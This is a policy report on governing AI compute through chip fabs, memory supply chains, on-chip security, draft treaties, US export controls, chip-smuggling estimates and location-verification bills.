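Large chip clusters are more detectable than algorithms, meaning outsiders can find them more easily. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, so it needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can see, while an algorithm may fit on a few pages. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two well-known models. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

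The "high" rating for computing power therefore holds only for large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They also report that Epoch AI located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its survey of large data centers, although it could trace 15.7 million to an owner. The best reason to start governance at the factory is that chips are much easier to count as they leave it than to find later.

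Excludability is the ability to keep others from using something. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can disconnect it, and two people can't use the same processing time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them once they are published, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Governments can limit access to talent through visas, but civil liberties rightly restrict how far they can go. Cloud computing makes chips less excludable because a customer who cannot buy them may still be able to rent them, so data center operators would have to check who their customers are.

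Computing power is also easy to quantify. Inspectors can count chips and multiply by each chip's specified performance. Talent has no comparable unit, since citation counts favor older researchers and differ between fields. Data can be measured by volume, but volume is a poor measure of quality.

Governing AI at the chip factory is easier because a regulator has to deal with only a handful of suppliers. Regulating data or researchers would be harder, since data comes from almost everywhere and Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI.

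Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties can give governments three capacities. Visibility is knowing who is developing advanced AI, and a record of every chip that leaves a fab would be a start. Allocation is influencing who gets computing power and for what, for example by reserving some for medical research. Enforcement is making people follow the rules, perhaps by denying chips to a company that breaks them. The authors disagree among themselves about which of these policies would be desirable.

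The argument for governing AI at the chip factory is convincing for projects that need thousands of chips and weak for those that need a few dozen. A factory can help a government most by revealing how many chips exist and who received them first, but it can't reveal what anyone does with them.

### Privacy, bluntness and abuse of power

Counting chips at a fab threatens personal privacy less than most forms of AI oversight, because it reveals nothing about anyone's data or software. The threat grows if governments try to track every chip to its user. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes exempting consumer devices, because policing them would mean surveilling people's own computers. A draft treaty discussed below would exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would reach the limit.

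Protecting commercial secrets is a bigger problem, because inspectors at TSMC's Phoenix fab would learn its output, yields and customers' orders. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with this information would be an attractive target for spies.

Some critics consider the approach too blunt. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that the debate has shifted from treating computing power as a bottleneck for frontier research to treating it as a measure of how easily someone could turn AI into a weapon. Small specialized models can be dangerous, and large ones can be harmless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. Shavit accepts part of the criticism, noting that beneficial and criminal models can require the same hardware to train.

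This is a good reason not to use chip counts to decide which models are dangerous, but a weaker reason not to count chips at all, because a government needs to know who can build the largest models before it can test them. Sastry and colleagues would restrict computing power only where waiting for harm to occur would be unacceptable, and would regularly review the list of controlled technologies.

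Abuse of power is the most serious of these objections. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that organizations with the most computing power also decide what gets built and evaluated. An authority that could stop a fab or disable chips remotely would have some of the same power, and a government could use it against political opponents or commercial rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would help, though the simplest protection is to let inspectors count and report but not switch anything off.

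### Following chips from the fab to the data center

Production control would begin with each country declaring every fab able to make AI chips, along with its equipment and capacity. Scher and Thiergart (discussed below) count fewer than 20 fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips, and Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nm or below. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes that fabs report production volumes, chip specifications and sales to a global registry.

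Nuclear inspections show that such declarations can fail when a country hides entire facilities. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under full international safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the safeguards did not detect. Iraq did some of its work in buildings next to declared sites, and inspectors learned of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War.

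A secret leading-edge fab would be harder to build, because ASML knows where its EUV machines go. In China, inspectors would also need to track the older DUV machines, because chipmakers there use them to make AI chips.

Next, inspectors would count wafers. Fabs already mark each wafer and record its progress through hundreds of steps, but it is difficult to make sure that the fab hasn't altered those records. Inspectors could film key machines, as Shavit suggests, or install their own counters on them.

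Suppose a process needs 14 EUV exposures per wafer. A batch of 1,000 wafers should then require 14,000 exposures. If the counters show 14,700, the extra 700 are enough for 50 undeclared wafers, or about 1,100 accelerators. The fab might have an innocent explanation, such as redoing failed exposures, but it would have to show the records.

Counting dies is harder because many of them don't work. At the 64 dies per wafer and 70% yield used earlier, 1,000 wafers contain 64,000 dies, of which about 45,000 pass and 19,000 fail. A dishonest fab could report good dies as failures. If it reported a 70% yield but its true yield were 75%, it would have 48,000 good dies and could hide about 3,000 of them, enough for 1,500 accelerators.

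The fab would therefore have to keep its rejected dies until inspectors had counted them and watched their destruction. If it had removed the 3,000 good ones, the pile would be short. If it had left them there to collect later, inspectors could retest a random sample:

1 − (16,000/19,000)^20 ≈ 0.97

A sample of 20 dies would have a 97% chance of including at least one that worked. Real inspections would be more complicated because designers sell some partly faulty dies in weaker products, so the records would need a separate category for those dies.

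Each good die would also need an identity that is hard to copy. The fab could burn a number into the chip, or the designer could use a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose response depends on tiny random differences between chips. Sastry and colleagues consider it an open problem to add such an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. The packaging plant would record which dies and memory stacks went into each accelerator.

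A chain of custody would show who held each part at every stage. If a box of dies disappeared between Phoenix and a packaging plant in Taiwan, the last recorded holder would be responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this responsibility gives every company in the chain a strong reason to prevent theft and smuggling.

Chips become harder to trace after packaging because some customers buy from Nvidia directly, while others buy from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro or from resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that following the paper trail of every exported chip is not feasible, and recommends tracing a random sample from the manufacturer to the final data center.

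Sampling works well when a large share of the chips is missing. If 1% of a batch of 22,500 accelerators had disappeared, inspectors checking 300 would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of the missing chips. If only 0.1% had disappeared, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Failing to detect a few stolen chips poses little danger, because a frontier training run needs thousands.

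But a sample can only include chips on the register. If a factory never declared an accelerator, auditors have no serial number to ask about. Inspectors need a second source of information to find undeclared chips.

### The memory cross-check

The companies that make high-bandwidth memory can provide one. Assume that a fab declares 1,000 wafers with 45 good dies each, and that each accelerator uses two dies and eight memory stacks:

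1,000 × 45 = 45,000 good dies

45,000 / 2 = 22,500 accelerators

22,500 × 8 = 180,000 memory stacks

Inspectors would compare this with the memory makers' delivery records. If SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had delivered 200,000 stacks for these accelerators, the extra 20,000 would be enough for another 2,500 accelerators. Either the fab would have made undeclared dies, or someone would be storing the memory. If the records showed only 160,000 stacks, 5,000 dies would have no memory. They might be in a warehouse, or someone might have packaged them with memory from an undeclared source.

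Small differences would be normal because some packages fail. Epoch AI estimates a failure rate of 1% to 5% for the older version of CoWoS, which would mean that 225 to 1,125 of the 22,500 accelerators never leave the plant. A packager with a 1% failure rate could claim 3% and divert 450 working accelerators. Inspectors would need to see the failed packages as well as the rejected dies, and to know how much memory the packager had in stock and how many memory stacks each product used.

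The check is useful mainly because different companies, often in different countries, make the logic dies and the memory. To hide an accelerator, a fab would need a memory maker to falsify its records too. A country that made both could arrange this more easily. Designers could also avoid the check by using ordinary memory, but their chips would be much slower at many AI tasks.

Epoch AI's memory estimates show that rough monitoring is possible even without factory inspections. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to Chinese customers in December 2024 would be enough for 875,000 accelerators at eight stacks each. Outsiders noticed the shipments but could not tell where the memory went next. A regulator with the companies' records could track the memory much better.

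### What inspectors can and cannot check at a fab

Inspectors can count wafers, test dies and compare deliveries, but they can't always tell what a chip does by looking at it. A bare accelerator die can look much like a large server processor. A finished accelerator is easier to recognize because it has memory stacks beside its processor.

Scher notes that foundries know a lot about the chips they make, and that experts can work out a chip's performance from its design or by taking a finished one apart. A foundry also gives each customer a process design kit, the rules and components for designing chips for its fab, and could refuse the kit to unapproved customers. The companies that sell chip design software, mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, could also screen their customers.

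Proving that a chip matches its approved design is harder. Inspectors would have to scan billions of tiny features in several layers and compare them with the design code. Baker and colleagues list automating this process as an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, inspectors could miss a small hidden change.

No inspection at a fab can establish what a customer will do with a chip. The same accelerator can train a model, run a chatbot or simulate the weather. Even an honest customer may not know how its chips will be used, because it can resell them or rent them out.

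Fabs could borrow some methods from arms control to protect trade secrets during inspections. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host country put a soft cover over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. A fab could let inspectors' counters read wafer numbers while hiding the machine settings. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* estimates that inspections for large-scale AI would cost less than, or very roughly the same as, those that countries already accept for nuclear technology.

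Another precedent, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, suits chips less well. Under it, American and Soviet inspectors stood outside each other's missile plants and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. But a thousand wafers, enough for 22,500 accelerators, weigh about 130 kilograms and fit in a van, so inspectors would have to work inside the fab.

### Who would run the system

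Three proposals show how much the plans for controlling production differ. Shavit wants governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs, whatever those rules are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart list possible measures and estimate how soon each could be ready. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty to stop the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Thiergart and Abecassis wrote the last two works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI a threat to human survival.

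| | Shavit | Scher and Thiergart | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the factory | Monitor production lines and count chips | Register plants, inspect and film fabs, test sample chips | Monitor logic, memory and packaging; halt plants that inspectors cannot track |
| After the factory | Secure transport and a directory of owners | Custody records, a location registry, data center inspections | Advance approval of every transfer; large clusters only at declared sites |
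| Who runs it | A consortium of governments | A central verifier with international inspectors | A technical body under a council led by the US and China |
| Authors' view of feasibility | Counting chips fairly simple; checking their use partly unsolved | Fab inspections possible within a year; secure chips at least two years away | Technically feasible, but without political support today |

The draft treaty is by far the most demanding. Article VI covers production from the fabrication of memory and logic dies until the finished chips are in a declared data center. Member countries could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would require the council's unanimous consent, because a machine can make chips for many years after a country leaves the treaty. The treaty would normally forbid selling chips or chipmaking equipment to non-member countries.

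Other articles fill some of the gaps in production control. Countries would update their registers of large clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. These duties would make it possible to track far more chips than current export rules do, because every owner of a large cluster would have to take part.

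The council would initially have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. That reflects their power over AI, but most of the factories to inspect would be in Taiwan. As a precedent, the draft cites Taiwan's acceptance of international nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. Chip inspections would be much more sensitive. Taiwan would have good reason to refuse access to anyone who might report TSMC's methods to Beijing, and the draft does not explain how to prevent such reporting.

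Experts also disagree about how ready fab inspections are. Scher and Thiergart rate their feasibility as high and think they could begin in less than a year. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates their readiness as only medium, meaning that inspections still need significant work. Scher and Thiergart's estimate assumes strong government support. With that support, cameras and visits could probably start within a year, but agreeing on what inspectors may see would take longer.

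Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, including the draft treaty and Scher and Thiergart's menu. Six would track chip production, but only three would inspect fabs and only two would cap production. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is technically feasible today. They expect the search for existing hidden chips to fail first as developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power.

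### Production caps and moratoriums

Article VI would also let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Owners could still replace old chips and expand a little for approved uses. The limit is meant to prevent a country from building so much production capacity that it could leave the agreement and quickly race ahead.

By a rough calculation, such a cap could be low enough for a single fab to make all the logic dies. If the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips lasted five years each, owners would need about 4 million replacements a year. At 22,500 accelerators per 1,000 wafers, making them would take around 180,000 wafers a year, or 15,000 a month, which a fab the size of TSMC's first one in Phoenix could produce.

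The cap would therefore do little to limit capacity to make logic dies. Leading-edge fabs would keep making phone and computer chips, and a country that left the agreement could switch those fabs to accelerators as soon as it had suitable designs. Limits on HBM and advanced packaging capacity would be more effective, because AI companies already use most of both and the plants take years to build.

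The cap would also need to account for differences in chip performance, since one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s. It would make sense to set the cap in H100-equivalents, which the draft treaty uses to define large clusters. The treaty separately restricts research into faster AI chips, which would otherwise let computing power grow under a cap on the number of chips.

Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler but harsher option, a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. Inspectors would only have to confirm that production had stopped, without tracking chips or examining anyone's software. Satellites and electricity records can help confirm a shutdown. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of verified fab shutdowns as high.

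Those methods work best if the whole fab closes, but closing it would also stop production of the phone, computer and server chips that make up most of its output. Keeping the fab open for other products would require the same inspections that the moratorium is supposed to avoid. Stopping HBM production would do less damage, since few products besides accelerators need it. Neither version of the moratorium would affect the millions of AI chips already in use.

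### Building security into chips

Chips could also have some inspection features built in. Most designs start by giving each chip a unique secret digital key, which it uses to sign messages so that an inspector can confirm which chip sent them. Secure boot then makes the chip refuse any firmware (its basic control software) that lacks an approved digital signature. Together, these features give an inspector some confidence that the chip is running the approved firmware and that its records are genuine.

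Shavit would use that firmware to record how people train AI models. From time to time, the chip would save a fingerprint, known as a hash, of the part of the model in its memory. The hash changes if the model changes but doesn't reveal the model. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, repeat short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust, and check that the results matched the hashes.

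This would let a company prove what it had trained without handing over its model or data. But researchers have not found a reliable way to rule out a false training record that produces the same fingerprint, and other teams have fooled earlier versions of the method.

Other proposals would limit what a chip can do. Sastry and colleagues discuss restricting the connections between chips, so that nobody could join too many into one cluster, and requiring approval from several parties for a very large training run. Some designs would let a chip report its approximate location, which lawmakers have also considered.

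The design firm and the fab would both have to cooperate. Nvidia decides which circuits go into its chips and writes the firmware, so TSMC cannot add a security feature without changing Nvidia's design. TSMC makes the physical chip, so Nvidia's design offers little protection if someone at the fab alters the chip or copies its secret keys. The packaging and testing plants matter too if they install the keys. A government could require TSMC to reject designs without the approved features, but it would still need Nvidia to develop them and keep the firmware secure.

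Rival governments would have even more reason for suspicion. China might fear that an American-designed chip contained a hidden way to spy on its users or shut the chip down, while the United States might fear that a Chinese fab had disabled the recording features. Baker and colleagues call this the problem of untrusted suppliers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that experts from each country examine the designs and test randomly chosen chips. Publishing the design of the security circuits would also help. Shavit reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use one such design, Caliptra.

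Some of the parts already exist, such as the secret key in Nvidia's H100, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the H100 could withstand a determined government with physical access to it. They expect secure new chips to take at least two years, and Scher and colleagues estimate two to five. Barnett and colleagues rate the ability to verify such features in new chips as low.

A separate security processor could be ready sooner. It would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed case that disables the chip if anyone tries to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and that producing the devices and attaching them to existing chips would take another year. Inspectors would first have to find those chips, which is much easier if someone has tracked them since they left the factory.

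New security features could spread quickly while chip production is growing. If the world's AI computing power kept doubling every seven months and every new chip had these features, about 70% of that computing power would be on secure chips after a year. However, the older chips would still work, and anyone planning to break the rules would choose those.

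## How export law already reaches chips made abroad

Treaty inspectors at chip factories are still a proposal, but the United States already decides who may buy many of the accelerators that TSMC makes in Taiwan. It uses export controls, which require a seller to get a license to ship certain goods to certain buyers. Ordinary export controls apply to goods leaving the United States, and an accelerator shipped from Taiwan to a buyer elsewhere in Asia may never enter the country. American officials therefore rely on the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology.

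### How the foreign direct product rule works

Suppose a company in Singapore designs an accelerator with the processing power of Nvidia's H200. TSMC makes and packages it in Taiwan, a manufacturer in Malaysia builds it into servers, and a cloud company in Shanghai wants to buy them. Although no American company sells the chip, the Malaysian manufacturer still needs a license from the US Commerce Department because the chip meets the rule's conditions on origin, performance and destination.

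Origin is the easiest condition to meet. A chip meets it if the chip was produced directly from certain American software or technology, or in a plant where an essential machine is a product of American technology. The designers in Singapore used software from Synopsys or Cadence, and TSMC's fab contains machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The rule sets no minimum share of American content, so one essential machine is enough, even if it only tests the chips. Every leading-edge fab has such machines, so almost every advanced chip meets this condition.

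The conditions on performance and destination narrow the rule considerably. A phone chip from the same fab falls below the performance threshold. The same servers could go to a Japanese company's data center in Tokyo without a license, but not to a Chinese company's data center there, because the rule also applies to companies headquartered in China when they operate in other countries.

| Company | What it does | What US law requires of it |
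|---|---|---|
| Synopsys, United States | Supplies design software | Get a license for restricted customers and uses |
| Applied Materials, United States | Supplies machines to the fab | Get a license for restricted customers and uses |
| TSMC, Taiwan | Makes and packages the chip | Check what the chip is and who designed it |
| The designer, Singapore | Sells the chip to the server maker | Refuse the sale if it knows of an unlicensed shipment to China |
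| The server maker, Malaysia | Ships the servers to Shanghai | Get a license before shipping |

Any later owner has the same duty as the server maker, so a Malaysian data center that bought the servers and resold them to China a year later would need a license.

The Commerce Department can fine TSMC or cut off its supply of American machines, spare parts and software, even though American police cannot search a factory in Taiwan. The machines need constant servicing, so no leading-edge fab could run for long without that supply. TSMC also earns most of its revenue from American customers.

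The department showed how strong this threat is in 2020. In May it extended the rule to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei, which had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue the year before. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that month and shipped the last of them in September, before it bought its land in Phoenix.

### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to China, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts. A chip needed a license if it reached both of two limits. One was a score of 4,800 for total processing performance, the measure that the 2026 chip duty also uses. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for its connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both:

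624 × 8 = 4,992, with connections of 600 gigabytes per second

Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 had the same processing power as the A100 and was legal to sell.

The Commerce Department closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for connection speed. It also added a lower tier based on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the die's area in square millimeters. Without this tier, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones. The revision extended the license requirement to more than 40 countries.

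Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, stayed just below the lower tier. That tier began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2:

296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 fell below the first limit by a little over 1% and the second by about 9%. It kept very fast memory, which matters more than processing power for much of the work of running a finished model. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Designing chips to fall just below a published limit is lawful, and any numerical threshold gives chipmakers a reason to do it.

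In April 2025 the Trump administration also required a license for the H20, this time because of its memory and connection speeds. It reversed course in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, so sales did not recover.

### The Huawei dies and the foundry rule

The worst known failure of these controls happened at the foundry. In October 2024, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, analysts at TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei, but the Commerce Department blacklisted it in January 2025.

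Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's product specifications suggest that each die has roughly a third of an H100's processing power. Two million would then equal about 670,000 H100s, minus whatever Huawei lost in packaging.

TSMC knew what it was making but not who would end up with the dies. In January 2025 the Commerce Department responded with a rule on how foundries check their customers. A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic die, broadly one made at 16 nm or below, is meant for a restricted AI chip. It can drop that presumption if the designer is on an approved list or meets certain other conditions, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

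The transistor count is the density of the process multiplied by the area of the dies. At about 90 million transistors per square millimeter, typical of a 7 nm process, the limit corresponds to a total area of

30 billion / 90 million ≈ 330 mm²

Phone chips of 50 to 100 mm² fall well below the transistor limit, while an 800 mm² accelerator die exceeds it. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, because ordinary chips gain transistors with each new process.

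This is an improvement because a foundry can no longer rely on an unknown customer's description of its product. However, the improvement depends on packaging companies being honest, and it does not address what happens to an approved designer's chips after they are sold.

### The withdrawn Diffusion rule

The same week, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how the controls had grown from China and a few other countries under arms embargoes in 2022 to all but 18 countries in 2025. Those 18 allies could buy freely. Most other countries would have had a cap on total processing performance of 790 million each through 2027. An H100 scores 15,832, so the cap came to

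790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

with exceptions for small orders and for companies that met security standards. This was the closest the United States has come to allocating the world's supply of computing power. It would have given Washington a say over data centers in countries that were neither rivals nor suspected of helping one.

rebuilding.tech gives the reasoning behind such a wide net, which is that a ban on exports to one country fails unless it also covers the countries that might pass chips on. The cost is that American companies lose customers, and that those customers have a reason to look for suppliers outside the reach of US law. The Trump administration made a similar objection. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it.

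### Why H200s for China pass through the United States

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has almost seven times the processing performance of the H20. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began reviewing license applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case.

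White & Case lists the conditions for a license. The United States must have enough of the product, and making it for China must not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to verify their performance.

Without the testing requirement, Nvidia could send the H200 straight to China from Taiwan, where TSMC makes and packages it. Because of the requirement, the chips go through the United States, where customs officials collect the 25% duty because chips bound for re-export do not qualify for the exemptions. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they export the goods again, but White & Case note that this one is not refundable. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects the duty when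 the chips arrive.

The condition on foundry capacity is hard to meet if officials take it literally. TSMC makes H200 and Blackwell dies on the same N5 family of processes, which is fully booked. It could have used each wafer of H200 dies for China to make Blackwell dies for an American customer, provided that enough memory and packaging were available.

Beijing has been as much of an obstacle to H200 sales as Washington. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. China had let some in, and several large internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000, but it had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by early December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), though it still earned $2.4 billion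 from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that selling H200s helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without weakening China's drive to replace American chips. China's reluctance to approve the imports is evidence that this drive remains strong. That reluctance also limits the short-term help, because chips held in a Hong Kong warehouse are not being used to train models.

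As of early December 2026, the rules therefore block Blackwell chips from going to China, allow H200s case by case, and leave foundries responsible for checking unfamiliar chip designers. In April, Epoch AI noted that Chinese customers could generally still legally rent chips in other countries' data centers, subject to some restrictions. The Commerce Department has since issued rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it will apply worldwide, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

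### How many chips reach China illegally

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. He also said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Three months earlier, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) had used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to show that restricted chips were still reaching China.

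The most quoted figure is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives this figure as "one estimate" with no source. It most likely comes from Epoch AI, whose median estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range of 211,000 to almost 1.1 million.

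Many of the smuggled chips are newer than the H100, so the total in H100-equivalents is higher, with a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

Epoch AI combined two separate estimates, one based on allegations in indictments and news reports about chips that left legal channels, and the other on reports about the market for those chips inside China. The allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total, and prosecutors had not proved most of the allegations in court when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026.

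The largest unknown is how much smuggling nobody has detected. As an illustration, suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really did reach China:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 188,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

Epoch considers any figure from 10% to 80% plausible. It bases its central figure of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

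Other estimates are similar but provide little independent support. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of around 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, built on that estimate for 2025, and Epoch's model of the Chinese market also draws on it. It is safest to conclude only that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, because the estimates are too imprecise for their second digits to mean much.

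Smuggling seems to have grown as legal supplies shrank. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when the Commerce Department banned the A800 and its successor, the H800. Chinese companies had less reason to pay smugglers while they could buy those chips legally. Epoch found a similar effect after the H20 restrictions of April 2025.

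### Checking where chips are

BIS looks for smuggled chips using trade data, intelligence, tips from companies and visits to foreign buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. Location verification would help investigators by showing which chips are no longer where they should be.

In a 2026 CSET study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of check: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They judged each on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and ping-based verification, a type of geolocation, met all four criteria.

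In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond and have to go both ways. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds, its distance is at most

200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km

which rules out China. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal faster. The proof holds only if the reply really came from that chip, so it depends on nobody copying the chip's secret key.

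The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and in-person inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still recommend inspections as a follow-up, since someone has to check in person when a chip stops responding to pings.

CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best, Voltgrid News reports. That is good enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not to tell two neighboring data centers apart. Pings also can't show who is using a chip, so they would not reveal a Chinese company renting it over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this a central objection, arguing that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a sound objection to relying on location alone, but a weaker one to checking for smuggling,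 because investigators then need to know where the chips are.

### What the two bills would require

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported or change hands abroad. The department could choose among methods that include periodic audits and pings. Companies would have to report signs of tampering and any chips whose location they could not confirm.

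The choice of method matters more than the deadline. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would also accept attestations from companies, but CSET's criteria would exclude any that a determined smuggler could fake. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that predictable audits would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. The department could still order surprise visits, but the bill would not require them.

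Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because the department would have two years to study them and up to two more to require them. The committee's version would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. That record would be the closest thing in American law to the chain of custody that treaty researchers propose.

The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's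 request for comment.

Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account more believable. On November 30, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The company has not said when the requirement will start. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 1% of Nvidia's AI chips worldwide. It relies on signed reports from the chips, which only the Blackwell and Rubin generations can produce, so it could not track the older H100s and H200s this way.

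Nvidia has also said that it wants no backdoors or kill switches in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill requires no mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch. The clause addresses the objection to compulsory kill switches, but a poorly designed tracking feature could still give hackers a new way in.

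The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, or until about mid-2028. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that, under the version added to the Senate's defense bill in July, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports of less advanced chips would not reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity or give unauthorized users remote access. The department could not issue blanket approvals. Faisal adds that Congress would have 30 days to block a license.

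Most of this resembles current policy, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, presents it as writing President Trump's restrictions into law. But under the bill, a president could no longer drop the ban on Blackwell sales by changing a regulation. The administration restricted the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months, so an 18-month commitment would be a considerable change.

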